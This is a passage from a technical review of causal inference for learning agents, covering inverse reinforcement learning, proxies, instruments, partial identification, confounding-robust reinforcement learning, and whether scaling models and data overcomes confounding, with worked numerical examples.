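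When two experts share the same rewards, both sets of values must lead to those rewards. For each action, T₁ and T₂ are the tables of probabilities of moving from one state to another in the two settings, and γ₁ and γ₂ are the weights the experts put on the next step. Placing I − γ₁T₁ and I − γ₂T₂ side by side, where I is the identity matrix, and stacking the results for all actions gives a single matrix. The rewards are identified, up to adding a constant, exactly when this matrix has rank 2S − 1, where S is the number of states. This means the two settings must differ enough that only one set of rewards, up to that constant, explains both experts. In the colleague example, S is 2 and the matrix has rank 3.

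The settings need not differ much. In a grid of 100 squares, it was enough for one expert's moves to go astray with probability 0.4 and the other's with 0.2. Two experts in the same setting can also be enough if one is more patient than the other.

Rolland and colleagues prove that a learner can never fully identify the rewards, however many experts it watches, if part of the state changes regardless of what anyone does. The weather is an example, since nobody's choices reveal how much they like one kind of weather for its own sake. The learner may still be able to predict behaviour, which is often all it needs. In a grid with wind, four experts who had faced different wind patterns were enough to predict the best behaviour under any other pattern. In general, the learner can predict the best behaviour in a new setting when watching an expert there would not narrow the possible rewards any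 further, because all the remaining rewards then lead to the same behaviour.

For a learner with several partners, changing who works with whom can replace changing the environment. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, study agents that value their own rewards plus some multiple of their companions' average reward. This multiple, called altruism, is negative for an agent that likes to see others do badly. If Ann keeps passing Bob ingredients, she may enjoy passing them or she may want Bob to succeed. Pairing her with Carol, who wants something else, helps to separate these explanations. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that two groups per agent are enough to determine everyone's altruism exactly, and their rewards up to a constant, if the groups' dynamics differ enough to satisfy Rolland's condition.

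They also compared recordings of varied groups with more recordings of a single group. In a simulated kitchen with three chefs, every method received 1,000 recordings. On a scale where random guessing scores 1, their main method's error in estimating altruism was 0.008 when the recordings covered all three pairs, and 0.076 when they covered only one. In randomly generated three-player games, the errors were 0.024 and 0.352. A second method gained much less from varied groups in those games, with errors of 0.040 and 0.059, so the benefit depends on the method as well as the data.

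The chefs recorded in the kitchen were all slightly antisocial. An earlier method misjudged their motives, and when the experimenters used the rewards it inferred to build a more altruistic assistant, the assistant's partner did no better and sometimes did worse. The theory assumes, among other things, that agents know one another's preferences and are equally altruistic towards everyone. Many real teams would violate these assumptions.

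### The limits of experiments

Random actions lose little in the running example. Tossing a coin to decide whether to help brings reciprocation in half the rounds, compared with 55 per cent for never helping, so 400 random rounds bring about 20 fewer reciprocations. But for a car or a surgical robot, a single random action could be disastrous. The study of causal world models advises against uniform randomisation outside simulation without a separate safety layer.

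Randomising actions is harder in teams, because if four agents each act at random 10 per cent of the time, all four do so together in only one step in 10,000. Choosing when to randomise can reduce the number of random actions needed. In the study's noughts-and-crosses games, making one random move per game produced the required examples of single departures from expert play in about a fiftieth as many games as wholly random play.

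People may also object to an assistant that decides by coin toss whether to help them. A learner can restrict its experiment to partners who agree to take part, but they may be unusually patient or trusting, so a result that is correct for them may be wrong for others. Kallus and colleagues mention hormone replacement therapy, where a large observational study and a later randomised trial reached opposite results. Confounding in the observational study may explain the difference, but the trial's participants were also younger and healthier.

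Partners may behave differently because they notice the experiment. Kallus and colleagues assume that being in the experiment does not itself change anyone's outcomes, and point out that this fails if people who know they are in a study react differently to the same treatment. A partner's response can also depend on why the learner acted. Someone who returns a favour because it seemed kind may not return one decided by a coin flip. The experiment then correctly measures the effect of random favours, but the learner wanted to know the effect of favours that seem kind.

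A partner may also adapt when a trial becomes a permanent policy, much as the seller in the earlier example accepted fewer low offers after receiving a high one. The usual way to predict behaviour under new rules is to infer what the agents want from records of their behaviour under the old rules, then work out how they would play under the new ones. This assumes that the agents are rational and that the model of them is correct. *Robust Multi-agent Counterfactual Prediction* (2019) instead calculates how far the prediction could move if those assumptions were somewhat wrong.

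The partners in an experiment may differ from those the learner meets next, even if they never notice or adapt. In the running example, help lowers reciprocation by 0.10 whether or not the partner has time, so the result applies to any mix of partners. Suppose instead that help raises reciprocation by 0.20 among partners with time and lowers it by 0.40 among those without. With equal numbers of each, even a perfect experiment gives an average effect of −0.10. In a new team where 90 per cent of partners have time, the effect is 0.9 × 0.20 − 0.1 × 0.40 = +0.14. A learner that had recorded who had time could calculate this from the old experiment. Otherwise, it would have to run a new experiment with the new team.

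## Learning without experiments: extra measurements, proxies and bounds

A learner often cannot randomise anything, because it may have only an earlier agent's log or random actions may be too risky. It then needs other information about the hidden factor, and what it can conclude depends on how good that information is.

### Recording the confounder

The simplest remedy is to record U. In the running example, the learner then finds the true effect of −0.10 both among partners with time and among those without. It can calculate the overall rates with the earlier formula for interventions:

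P(y | do(a)) = Σ P(y | a, u) P(u).

This is *back-door adjustment*. In Pearl's graphs, a back-door path runs from the action to the outcome and starts with an arrow pointing into the action. The formula is correct for any set of recorded variables that blocks all such paths and includes nothing the action affects, provided both actions occur in every group.

Most records are less reliable than this. Suppose the log contains W, a guess at whether the partner has time, based on the length of its task queue. W is right in 80 per cent of rounds, whatever the agent did and however the partner responded.

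| W | Reciprocation after help | Reciprocation without help | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Time" | 0.671 | 0.550 | +0.121 |
| "No time" | 0.450 | 0.329 | +0.121 |

Adjusting for W moves the estimate from +0.20 to about +0.12, which removes a quarter of the bias. When W reads "time", 94 per cent of the partners who received help really had time, compared with 50 per cent of those who received none. Further rounds only make the learner surer of +0.12. If W were right 90 per cent of the time, the estimate would be +0.04. The sign is correct only once W is right about 94 per cent of the time. Epidemiologists call the remaining bias *residual confounding*. The review *Considerations related to vaping as a possible gateway into cigarette smoking* cites a warning that error rates as low as 10 per cent can prevent adequate control.

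A learner that knows W's error rate can correct for it. In 30 per cent of all rounds the agent helps and the partner reciprocates, and in 22.8 per cent W also reads "time". If x is the share of all rounds in which the agent helps, the partner reciprocates and the partner really has time, then 0.8x + 0.2(0.30 − x) = 0.228, so x = 0.28, as in the original table. Repeating this for the other three combinations of action and response recovers the rest of the table and the effect of −0.10. However, the learner must get the 80 per cent figure from outside the log, perhaps by questioning a sample of partners, and must assume that W is equally accurate in every kind of round.

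### Two proxies instead of one

W is a *proxy*, a recorded variable that carries partial information about a hidden one. With a second suitable proxy, the learner no longer needs the error rate. This approach, *proximal causal inference*, gives the two proxies different roles. As *ProximalFM* (2026) describes them, a treatment-side proxy may be directly related to the choice of action, and an outcome-side proxy may directly affect the outcome. *Proximal Causal Learning under Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) requires the treatment-side proxy to be unrelated to the outcome among cases with the same action and the same U. It also requires the outcome-side proxy to be unrelated to both the action and the treatment-side proxy among cases with the same U.

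In the running example, let W be the outcome-side proxy and Z, the partner's calendar, be the treatment-side proxy. Z is right 70 per cent of the time, but the learner doesn't know the error rate of either proxy.

| Action | Z | Share of rounds in which W reads "time" | Reciprocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help | "Time" | 0.742 | 0.652 |
| Help | "No time" | 0.579 | 0.516 |
| No help | "Time" | 0.421 | 0.484 |
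| No help | "No time" | 0.258 | 0.348 |

For a given action, both columns of figures change with Z only because the share of partners with time changes. They therefore lie on a straight line, and here reciprocation changes by 0.833 for each unit of change in W. Over all rounds, W reads "time" half the time. It would still do so if something outside set the action, because help does not affect W. Following each line to 0.5 gives

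P(Y=1 | do(A=1)) = 0.516 − 0.833 × 0.079 = 0.45

P(Y=1 | do(A=0)) = 0.484 + 0.833 × 0.079 = 0.55.

The learner has found the true effect without ever seeing U.

The learner computes the slope of the line by dividing by the difference in W between the two readings of the calendar. If the calendar were unrelated to the partner's time, that difference would be zero and the slope would be undefined. The general requirement is *completeness*, which *Semiparametric proximal causal inference* (2020) interprets as the proxies having enough variability relative to U. For categorical variables, *Proximal mediation analysis* (2021) notes that each proxy needs at least as many categories as U. Two yes-or-no proxies would therefore not be enough if partners had three relevant levels of spare time. A richer collection of proxies could help, so recording additional variables may be more useful than recording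 more interactions.

No finite sample can confirm completeness in general, because distributions that violate it can come arbitrarily close to ones that satisfy it. Near-violations also make estimates very noisy. If the calendar were right only 51 per cent of the time, the two groups of helped rounds would differ by less than one percentage point in W, and the slope would be a ratio of two tiny differences.

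A proxy in the wrong role causes bias that more data cannot remove. Suppose dealing with help lengthens the partner's queue, so that W reads "time" 15 percentage points less often after help. The same calculation then gives +0.025. *Fortified Proximal Causal Inference with Many Invalid Proxies* (2025) warns that researchers often use domain knowledge to judge whether a proxy is valid, which can be subjective and unreliable. The method in *Proximal Balancing for Causal Effect Estimation under Unmeasured Confounding* (Jung, 2026) avoids assigning roles. It learns a compact summary of the proxies and other recorded variables that makes the treatment groups comparable, then adjusts for that summary.

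### Earlier observations as proxies

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* uses the previous and current observations as its two proxies for the full state, which includes a hidden context such as a patient's risk profile. This context influences the doctor's treatment, the patient's next condition and the reward. To correct the expected reward, the method inverts the matrix of probabilities of each current observation given the previous one and the action. This inversion corresponds to dividing by the difference in W above.

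The method fails if the context is redrawn independently at every step, because the previous observation then carries no information about the current context. It would not help in the running example, but it might if each partner's spare time persisted from one step to the next. Repeated observations of one partner could then be used for this method as well as for comparing the partner with itself.

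The paper tests the method on a simulated nine-hour course of treatment with four recorded health states, three treatments and a hidden risk that is either low or high. A naive model predicted single steps well, but its errors built up over longer forecasts. The corrected model had smaller errors from the second step onwards, though its policy earned only about 1.4 per cent more reward. These results call for caution because the simulation does not meet a condition of the theorem, which requires the matrix linking full states to previous observations to have an inverse. Four health states and two risk levels make eight full states, so the matrix is eight by four and has no inverse. The correction also covers only the rewards. The model of how patients' conditions change still averages over the risk levels that accompanied each treatment in the log, so it remains confounded.

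### Instruments

An *instrument* is a variable that affects the action (relevance), is independent of the hidden confounder (independence), and affects the outcome only through the action (exclusion).

Suppose that in half the rounds, on a schedule unrelated to the partner, the logged agent's software reminded it to help. With the reminder, the agent helped 90 per cent of partners with time and 30 per cent of the others; without it, 70 and 10 per cent. Overall, the reminder raised the rate of help from 0.4 to 0.6 and lowered reciprocation from 0.51 to 0.49. Dividing the second change by the first gives −0.02/0.20 = −0.10, the true effect. This division works if the reminder changes the chance of help equally for both kinds of partner, or if help has the same effect on everyone. Both conditions hold here.

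More rounds do help in this case, but the learner needs about 10,000 of them for the estimate to be typically two standard errors from zero, compared with about 400 if a coin decided every action. Dividing by 0.20 also multiplies the bias from any violation of exclusion by five. If partners could see the reminder and reciprocated three percentage points more often when it appeared, the estimate would rise by 0.15, to +0.05.

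When two agents take turns, one agent's earlier move may serve as an instrument for the other's. Fu, Qi and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Human-Guided Human-Machine Interaction with Private Information*, study a cooperative game between Alice, a person, and Bob, a machine such as a chatbot. The learner has Alice's records but not Bob's private information, which may be related to Alice's actions and also affect rewards and later states. They use Bob's previous move as the instrument for Alice's next one.

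Relevance is plausible because Alice responds to what Bob has just done, and the learner can check it in the data. Independence is harder to defend. Fu and colleagues argue that Bob's move comes before his current private information, but they must also assume that this information is memoryless, meaning unrelated to the past once the current records are known. A lasting partner type violates this assumption because it influenced Bob's earlier move and still influences the outcome. The paper's motivating example is a chatbot with a hidden weakness, which would probably last from one question to the next.

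They acknowledge that exclusion fails because a chatbot's answer directly affects a customer's satisfaction. They replace it with conditions on how the private information may relate to Alice's behavior and the reward. It may make Alice more likely to act and also raise the reward, which is ordinary confounding. But anything that changes how the moves affect the reward must be uncorrelated with both Alice's tendency to act and how strongly she responds to Bob. Her responsiveness must also be uncorrelated with the part of the reward that doesn't depend on either move.

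A variant of the running example shows how this can be enough. Suppose the partner's previous move raises the agent's chance of helping from 0.5 to 0.7 if the partner has time, and from 0.1 to 0.3 if it does not. The move may also affect reciprocation directly. The learner splits the log by the previous move, so that this direct effect is constant within each half. The covariance between help and reciprocation in each half is then the effect of help times the variance of help, plus a confounding term of 0.05. The covariances are 0.029 and 0.025, and the variances are 0.21 and 0.25. Subtracting one half from the other cancels the confounding term:

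(0.025 − 0.029) / (0.25 − 0.21) = −0.10.

If the variances were equal, as they were with the reminder, the learner would divide zero by zero. Fu and colleagues' theorem also covers moves whose effects depend on each other.

### Recording what an agent was inclined to do

An agent's inclination can also carry information about a hidden factor. Suppose the learner advises the logged agent and knows what it is inclined to do before it acts. As in an earlier example, help raises reciprocation by 0.20 among partners with time and lowers it by 0.40 among the others. A randomised experiment finds an average effect of −0.10, which suggests never helping. But when the agent is inclined to help, 80 per cent of partners have time, so the effect is 0.8 × 0.20 − 0.2 × 0.40 = +0.08. When it is not inclined to help, the effect is −0.28, so the best policy is to follow the agent's inclination.

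In *Learning in Causal Markov Games*, Maiti and Bareinboim (2026) extend this idea to several agents. In a Markov game, agents act in a shared, changing state and receive rewards. A causal Markov game adds hidden circumstances for each agent that affect its inclination, the rewards and the next state. The agent's policy can consider this inclination and either follow or override it. They call such a policy counterfactual because it depends on what would happen if an agent inclined to do one thing did another.

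Their main example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two friends are caught after each crime and questioned separately, and each either stays silent or betrays the other. Hidden circumstances, such as the strength of the evidence, affect both their inclinations and their sentences. In one version of the game, both friends always read their circumstances correctly. In the other, they always misread them, so their inclinations are reversed. The table gives each friend's average payoff per round.

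| How both friends play | Circumstances read correctly | Circumstances misread |
|---|---|---|
| Always betray (the usual equilibrium) | −1.9 | −1.9 |
| Tit-for-tat (copy the other's last move) | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Follow their inclinations | 0 | −2.4 |
| Do the opposite of their inclinations | −2.4 | 0 |

Setting the friends' actions from outside produces the same results in both versions, so the learner cannot tell whether to trust the inclinations, even with unlimited randomised actions. To find out, it needs a record of the inclination alongside the action. Against an opponent who always betrays, a friend who follows correct inclinations gets 0 while the opponent gets −2.4, but a friend who follows mistaken inclinations gets −8.9. Maiti and Bareinboim prove that such a pair of versions exists for every Markov game in which some agent has at least two actions, and that the difference in payoffs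 can be arbitrarily large.

Their first algorithm, CNash-VI-FO, applies when everyone's inclinations become known after each step. It adds the inclinations to the state, estimates rewards and transitions for each combination, and then solves a game in which each player knows only its own inclination. With enough episodes, it probably finds policies from which no agent could gain more than a chosen amount ε by deviating. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number it needs is proportional to

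H⁴ S² M³ / ε²,

where H is the number of steps, S the number of states and M the number of joint actions. The comparable bound for ordinary Markov games has M instead of M³. With two players and two actions each, M is 4, so the bound is 16 times as large.

The second algorithm, CNash-VI-NO, handles two players when the opponent's inclinations stay hidden. Both players first act at random for many episodes. For any given pair of moves, the rewards are then a mixture over the opponent's possible inclinations, which the algorithm separates. This requires each inclination to produce a distinguishable pattern in the rewards and, where it affects them, in the transitions. The guarantee is weaker because it holds only as the number of exploration episodes goes to infinity, with no bound on how many are enough. The opponent must also agree to explore at random, which an adversary has little reason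 to do.

Both algorithms assume that agents' hidden circumstances are independent of one another and redrawn at every step. This excludes partners that share a hidden plan or have a lasting hidden type.

In the dilemma, CNash-VI-NO explored for 100,000 rounds and then played 10,000 rounds against each of two fixed opponents, tit-for-tat and one that always betrayed. Its total payoff stayed near zero, while tit-for-tat's ended at about −35,000 and the other opponent's at about −23,000. This test used only the version in which the friends read their circumstances correctly, so the algorithm did not have to learn to reverse its inclinations.

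A second set of experiments used simulated agents that chase targets in gusts of wind, which move the targets and black out the agents' sensors. During gusts, only the causal agents received an "inclination", a signal the simulator computed from the true positions. They earned more reward per agent in both tasks, with −24.0 against −31.9 in a cooperative task and 26.9 against 5.9 in one with an adversary. Each result comes from a single training run per method, and an advantage is unsurprising because the causal agents had better information. In the cooperative task, they were already ahead by 7.1 points in episodes with no wind, when the extra signal was switched off, so most of their 7.9-point lead cannot come from reading the signal during a gust. The adversarial task is better evidence because the lead grew from 3 points without wind to 29 with three or more gusts.

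### Bounds when the data cannot give one answer

If no extra measurement is available, the learner can still work out a range that must contain the effect. This is *partial identification*, which Manski did much to develop from around 1990. In the running example, help and reciprocation occur together in 30 per cent of rounds. In the 50 per cent of rounds without help, the log doesn't show what help would have done, so anywhere between none and all of those partners might have reciprocated. Therefore

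0.30 ≤ P(Y=1 | do(A=1)) ≤ 0.30 + 0.50 = 0.80.

By the same argument,

0.20 ≤ P(Y=1 | do(A=0)) ≤ 0.20 + 0.50 = 0.70.

The effect of helping lies between 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40 and 0.80 − 0.20 = +0.60. The effects in the three worlds that fit the log, −0.10, 0 and +0.20, all fall within this range.

More rounds reduce the sampling error at each end of the range, but they do not bring the ends closer together.

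| Rounds in the log | Typical standard error of each end | Range widened by two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.049 | −0.50 to +0.70 |
| 10,000 | 0.0049 | −0.41 to +0.61 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00049 | −0.401 to +0.601 |

For two actions and a yes-or-no outcome, this range always has width 1 and always includes zero, so the learner needs some assumption to find the sign of the effect. If it assumes only that the logged agent tended to help partners who were more likely to reciprocate anyway, the upper end falls to +0.20. The learner could also limit the strength of the hidden reasons by assuming that, for each action, the reciprocation rate missing from the log differs from the logged rate by at most δ. The effect then lies within δ of +0.20, so δ must be below 0.20 for the learner to conclude that helping increases reciprocation. In the running example, δ is 0.30, which is too large.

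Imperfect measurements can narrow the range too. Using the reminder as an instrument shrinks the range to between −0.31 and +0.49, without assuming that help affects everyone alike or that the reminder changes everyone's chance of help equally. *Partial Identification of Causal Effects Using Proxy Variables* (2023) derives ranges when only one of the two kinds of proxy is available. *Treatment Policy Design in the Presence of Measurement Error* (2026) derives them for a single noisy record, without further restrictions on how the errors arise. Its ranges depend on whether the record acts as a treatment-side or an outcome-side proxy.

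*Partial Identification Learning with Categorical Treatments for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) compared methods on simulated data with 12,000 observations and a valid instrument. As confounding grew, ordinary regression methods agreed less with the best treatment rule, and one fell to about 57 per cent agreement. Agreement declined more gradually for methods that used bounds derived from the instrument, because stronger confounding widened the bounds without making them wrong.

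### Acting on the worst case

A learner with only a range still has to act. One option is to choose the action with the best guaranteed result. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built this rule into DQN, the neural-network version of Q-learning. Their version, Causal-DQN, calculates a lower bound on the value of action a in state s:

P(a | s) × (observed reward + γ × value of the next state) + (1 − P(a | s)) × (lowest reward + γ × lowest state value).

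P(a | s) is how often the recorded player took action a in state s, and γ is the weight on future rewards. When the player took a different action, the algorithm assumes that a would have led to the worst reward and the worst next state.

They tested it on twelve Atari games in which a recorded player saw the whole screen but the learner saw only part of it. In Pong, the learner could not see the opponent. The recorded player tended to hit the ball towards the centre when the opponent was stuck in a corner, so central shots looked better in the recordings than they were. The table gives average scores for some of the games after a million training steps.

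| Game | Recorded player, full screen | DQN trained on the recordings | DQN playing the masked game | Causal-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.8 | −20.8 | −20.8 | 21.0 |
| Boxing | 89.0 | −9.8 | −0.6 | 71.5 |
| Breakout | 219.2 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 131.2 |
| Gopher | 5,480.6 | 752.0 | 288.8 | 7,327.2 |
| Road Runner | 16,560.6 | 1,168.0 | 1,154.0 | 27,414.0 |
| Mean of all twelve (random play = 0, recorded player = 1) | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 1.04 |

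Causal-DQN beat the recorded player in seven of the twelve games. However, the short training favours methods that learn from a good player's recordings, because the DQN that played the masked games itself typically began to improve only after about three million steps. Causal-DQN also gives low values to actions that the recorded player rarely took, which can help any learner that works from recordings, with or without confounding. The main comparison includes no other method that does this, so it does not show how much of the gain came from handling confounding.

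In the running example, the worst-case rule leads the agent to choose the wrong action. The lower bound on the rate of reciprocation is 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.30 for helping and 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.20 for not helping, so the agent helps. Helping brings reciprocation in 45 per cent of rounds, which is above the guaranteed 30 per cent, but not helping would bring it in 55 per cent.

The worst-case rule can also be too cautious. If a third option were known to bring reciprocation in 35 per cent of rounds, the rule would choose it even though both of the other actions are better. The rule especially undervalues actions that the logged agent rarely took. If the agent took an action in 5 per cent of rounds and it succeeded every time, the lower bound on that action's success rate would still be only 0.05.

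Acting on the worst case makes sense when a bad outcome would be disastrous or irreversible. It makes less sense when mistakes do little harm and the learner could try the action a few times, or when the worst case would require hidden reasons much stronger than anyone believes. In those cases, the learner can use the range to decide which assumption to check or which measurement to collect.

### Combining logs for a new setting

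A learner may also have logs from several settings, none of which matches the one where it will act. Liao and colleagues show how it can use different information from each. Leaving confounding aside at first, suppose W records whether a partner's workload is light, and help does not affect that workload. Partners in team 1 respond to help as those in the new team will, with 70 per cent reciprocating if their workload is light and 20 per cent if it is heavy. But only 20 per cent of workloads in team 1 are light. In team 2, 90 per cent of workloads are light, as in the new team, but 50 per cent of partners reciprocate if their workload is light and 40 per cent if it is heavy.

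The overall reciprocation rate after help is 0.30 in team 1 and 0.49 in team 2. Combining the responses from team 1 with the workloads from team 2 gives the correct rate for the new team:

0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.65.

Pooling the two logs would give a figure between 0.30 and 0.49, however large the logs were. If W lies on the path from the action to the outcome, the learner can similarly estimate the action's effect on W from one log and W's effect on the outcome from another.

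When the logs are also confounded, Liao and colleagues use instruments and proxies to identify each piece, then combine the pieces. Their algorithm chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across the models still consistent with the data. Unlike the caution in Causal-DQN, this caution covers only uncertainty that more data can remove. For simple linear models with suitable coverage, the bound on the policy's shortfall is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the sample size, so four times as much data halves the bound.

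The result depends on knowing which pieces stay the same between settings. In the example, the learner must know that the new team responds as team 1 does. If it mistakenly uses team 2's responses, more data will move its estimate toward 0.49 instead of 0.65.

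## Whether larger models and datasets overcome confounding

The logs in the examples so far recorded only a few variables. Language models and game-playing networks train on billions of records covering many people, places and tasks, and developers have improved them greatly by adding data and parameters. Researchers disagree about whether such scaling also overcomes confounding.

### Shorts, ice cream and sunshine

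Sceptics give the example of someone who wears shorts and buys ice cream when the sun shines. A model trained on data about clothes and purchases but not the weather will learn that shorts predict ice cream purchases. This helps to forecast sales, but an ice cream seller who persuaded people to wear shorts would not sell more, and might even sell less because shorts keep people cooler.

Suppose people wear shorts with probability 0.8 on sunny days and 0.2 on cloudy ones. They buy ice cream with probability 0.7 on sunny days and 0.1 on cloudy ones, whatever they are wearing.

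| Place | Sunny days | People in shorts who buy ice cream | Other people who buy ice cream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny town | 80% | 66% | 40% |
| Cloudy town | 20% | 40% | 14% |
| Both towns pooled | 50% | 58% | 22% |

With unlimited data from both towns, the model predicts that 58 per cent of people in shorts will buy ice cream. This is too low for the sunny town and too high for the cloudy one. Adding a hundred more towns would change this figure, but no single figure can be right for every town. The sceptics conclude that varied data are not enough. Either the mix of training data must match the place where the model will be used, or the data must show which place each record came from.

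A larger model or dataset would correct the forecasts but not the advice. Within each town, people in shorts buy ice cream about 26 percentage points more often than others, although the shorts have no effect. The model would need weather records or an experiment with shorts to learn that the shorts don't cause the purchases.

The sceptics worry about this because developers train language models largely to predict recorded text and then use them as agents, whose own choices can break the correlations in that text.

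### Knowledge from text, compression and practice

One reply is that text is full of causal knowledge. It includes the facts that hot weather makes people want ice cream, that the moon causes tides and that correlation is not causation. People also learn most of their science from books rather than from their own experiments.

A model can apply such knowledge to a log that omits the confounder. In the running example, its knowledge might include that colleagues tend to help people who have time to work with them. It might therefore give the coin-toss world a probability of only 0.1, below the one third at which helping would seem worthwhile, and correctly decide not to help. But if its general knowledge were wrong about this partner, a longer log of the same kind would not correct the error.

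The sceptics accepted that models would learn to discuss causes, but doubted that they would apply this knowledge reliably in unfamiliar situations or use it in their internal reasoning.

Another argument for scale is based on compression. To predict a huge dataset well, a model must describe it compactly, and one true cause can replace many superficial patterns. Ten yes-or-no signs of sunshine, such as shorts, ice cream and sunscreen, have ten frequencies and 45 pairwise correlations. A model with a hidden weather variable needs only 21 numbers: how often the sun shines, and how common each sign is on sunny and on cloudy days. A large network might therefore infer the weather even though nobody recorded it.

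This works because the ten signs are proxies for the weather, so the model benefits from extra variables as well as extra rows. With fewer variables, compression can lead to the wrong answer. In the running example, the coin-toss world takes three numbers to describe (the rate of help and the two reciprocation rates), while the spare-time world takes seven. Both fit the log equally well, so a learner that prefers the shorter description will wrongly conclude that helping works.

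The sceptics also answer that a model may find evidence of a hidden factor without being able to identify it or determine its value in each case. Gregor Mendel inferred hereditary factors he could not see, but he did so through experiments in which he chose which pea plants to cross.

A third reply is that practice can correct errors from passive training. This fits the earlier result that retraining an agent on its own actions removes self-delusion if the outcomes come from the real environment. The sceptics agree that training during use could help, but they warn that training on new recordings may only replace the old misleading correlations with new ones, which will fail when conditions next change. Interaction data are also slow and expensive to collect, although a larger model may need less of them.

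### Missing information or a failure to learn

Whether larger models and datasets should overcome confounding depends partly on whether the learner's input included the true cause, and whether the data included cases in which the true cause and the misleading clue pointed to different answers.

If a model that relies on a misleading clue fits the data worse than one that relies on the cause, the data contain what the learner needs. Relying on the clue is then a failure of learning, which more examples, a larger network or longer training may correct. If both models fit the data equally well, scale can help only by bringing in other information, such as another measurement, an experiment or knowledge from other sources.

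### Imitating game players

Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, provide some of the best evidence that scaling helps. They began with a toy version of de Haan and colleagues' braking problem. A network receives as input whether there is an obstacle, whether the brake light is on from the previous step, and three random numbers. It learns to imitate a driver who brakes exactly when there is an obstacle.

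Obstacles last for several steps, so the light is a good clue to what the driver will do. If obstacles and the gaps between them each last ten steps, copying the light gives the right action in 18 steps out of 20. Copying fails only on the step when an obstacle appears and the step when it disappears. On those two steps the obstacle and the light point to different actions, which makes it possible to tell the cause from the clue, and the network can see the obstacle.

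Yue and colleagues measured whether a network had learned the right rule with

c = log p(brake | obstacle, light off) − log p(brake | no obstacle, light on).

If these probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, c is about 4.6, and it grows without limit as the network approaches the correct rule. All the networks with non-linear layers came close to that rule, and deeper ones did so faster. A purely linear network made no progress. This is odd, because a linear rule solves the task and training such a network has no false minima. The training settings may be the cause.

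They then trained models of 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters on recordings of people playing more than 40 video games. The full dataset contains over 8,300 hours of play, and the scaling experiments used about 7,000. Each model received the screen and the player's earlier actions, and predicted the next action. Players hold down keys for many frames at a time, so a model can predict well by repeating the last action without using the screen.

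To measure how much a model relied on the screen, the researchers replaced some frames in a recording with frames from other scenes in the same game. They left the recorded actions unchanged and measured the change in the model's predictions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This "causality score" would be zero for a model that only repeats earlier actions.

Scores generally rose with model and dataset size, except with the smallest dataset of 30 million frames. Predictions improved too. According to the curve fitted to the largest model's results, each doubling of the data removes about 15 per cent of the gap between the model's error and a floor that more data cannot lower, so going from 30 million frames to 500 million roughly halves the gap. In a simple shooting game, the largest model scored 37 and the smallest 24, although the second smallest scored only 21.

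For most of these decisions, the screen showed what the player was reacting to, and the recordings included the moments when the player changed keys. The models were therefore mostly failing to learn from information they had, and scale helped. But players could also hear the game and remember events from minutes earlier, while the models received no sound and saw only the last 200 frames (ten seconds). The study does not show how much this mattered.

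The causality score also has limits. It shows that a model uses the images but not which part of them, so a model that braked whenever it saw a dashboard light could score well. Scores also kept rising after models had begun to overfit. Just under 1 per cent of the dataset came from people taking over when a trained model got stuck, so the data was not entirely passive. Those takeovers showed the models how to recover from situations that a model had created.

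In *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games*, Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues (2023) trained imitators on eight Atari games in which the expert and the imitator saw the same screen. With enough scale, the imitators matched the expert in every game except Space Invaders.

The results were different for NetHack, a dungeon game in which the expert was a program that kept track of past events and checked its inventory. The best imitator scored 7,784, while the expert's recordings averaged 17,274. Based on the fitted curve, scores would level off well below the expert's even with further scaling. Prediction error fell when the imitators received longer histories, up to about 4,096 steps, and when they could see the inventory.

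One would expect this if information were missing, but Tuyls and colleagues regard missing information as only one possible reason for the predicted plateau. They showed that the extra information improved predictions, but not that it raised scores in the game.

### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

Passive data can include experiments. If someone chose the actions in a log by tossing a coin, those actions are still randomised when a learner trains on the log. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an agent could learn from such records how to experiment.

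Each game had five variables, A to E, connected by a new causal graph. An expert first set each variable in turn and watched the others change, then used what it had learned to make one of them as large as possible. The agent learned only by imitating recordings of the expert. D never influenced E in the training graphs, even indirectly, but was the strongest influence on E in the test graphs. At test time, the agent performed its own experiments, discovered the connection and earned close to the maximum reward. Observing the variables at test time without setting them was not enough to achieve this.

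In these recordings, the expert's experiments did not depend on hidden facts, and the agent saw every result the expert used. The agent learned a procedure from the recordings that it could apply to new graphs, but it learned from its own experiments that D affects E.

Another of their tasks did lack information. The agent earned a reward for picking an object that was unique in colour, shape and texture, so no number of examples could show which feature mattered. Some agents also learned to predict explanations that mentioned only the object's shape, while others learned to predict explanations about its texture. When the researchers later separated the three features, the first group chose by shape and the second by texture, so the explanations had supplied the missing information. The agents would presumably have followed wrong explanations just as readily.

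Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only on text. After four worked examples, it could find the relevant feature by experiment, even when that feature had never been the right one in the examples. It succeeded only if the examples included explanations or reasoning. The researchers stress that confounding remains a problem for passive learners and that their causal graphs were small.

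Similarly, an agent that has read about many pricing experiments may learn to try both high and low offers on a new seller, but it still has to make those offers to find out what that seller accepts.

### How well current models experiment

Several benchmarks from 2026 test whether language models can choose and interpret their own experiments. In the simplest case, no variables are hidden. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery Bench*, gave agents a budget for observations and experiments and asked them to find the direct causes of an outcome. With 125 times the budget, the share of perfect answers rose from 17 to 78 per cent, even though the agent rarely held the other variables fixed while testing one. A few basic statistical tools did better still on the original budget by using observations, which took up little of it. This was possible because the records contained every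 variable, so the agent could adjust for any confounder.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right causes in 14 of 15 cases when it was given the results of suitable experiments, so its main weakness was choosing what to test. GPT-6 Astra solved all 15 cases in a fixed set without being given such results. These were failures of learning, which a newer model overcame. However, Liu and colleagues note that if a hidden cause affected a variable that the agent could not set, the agent would have no way to get that variable right.

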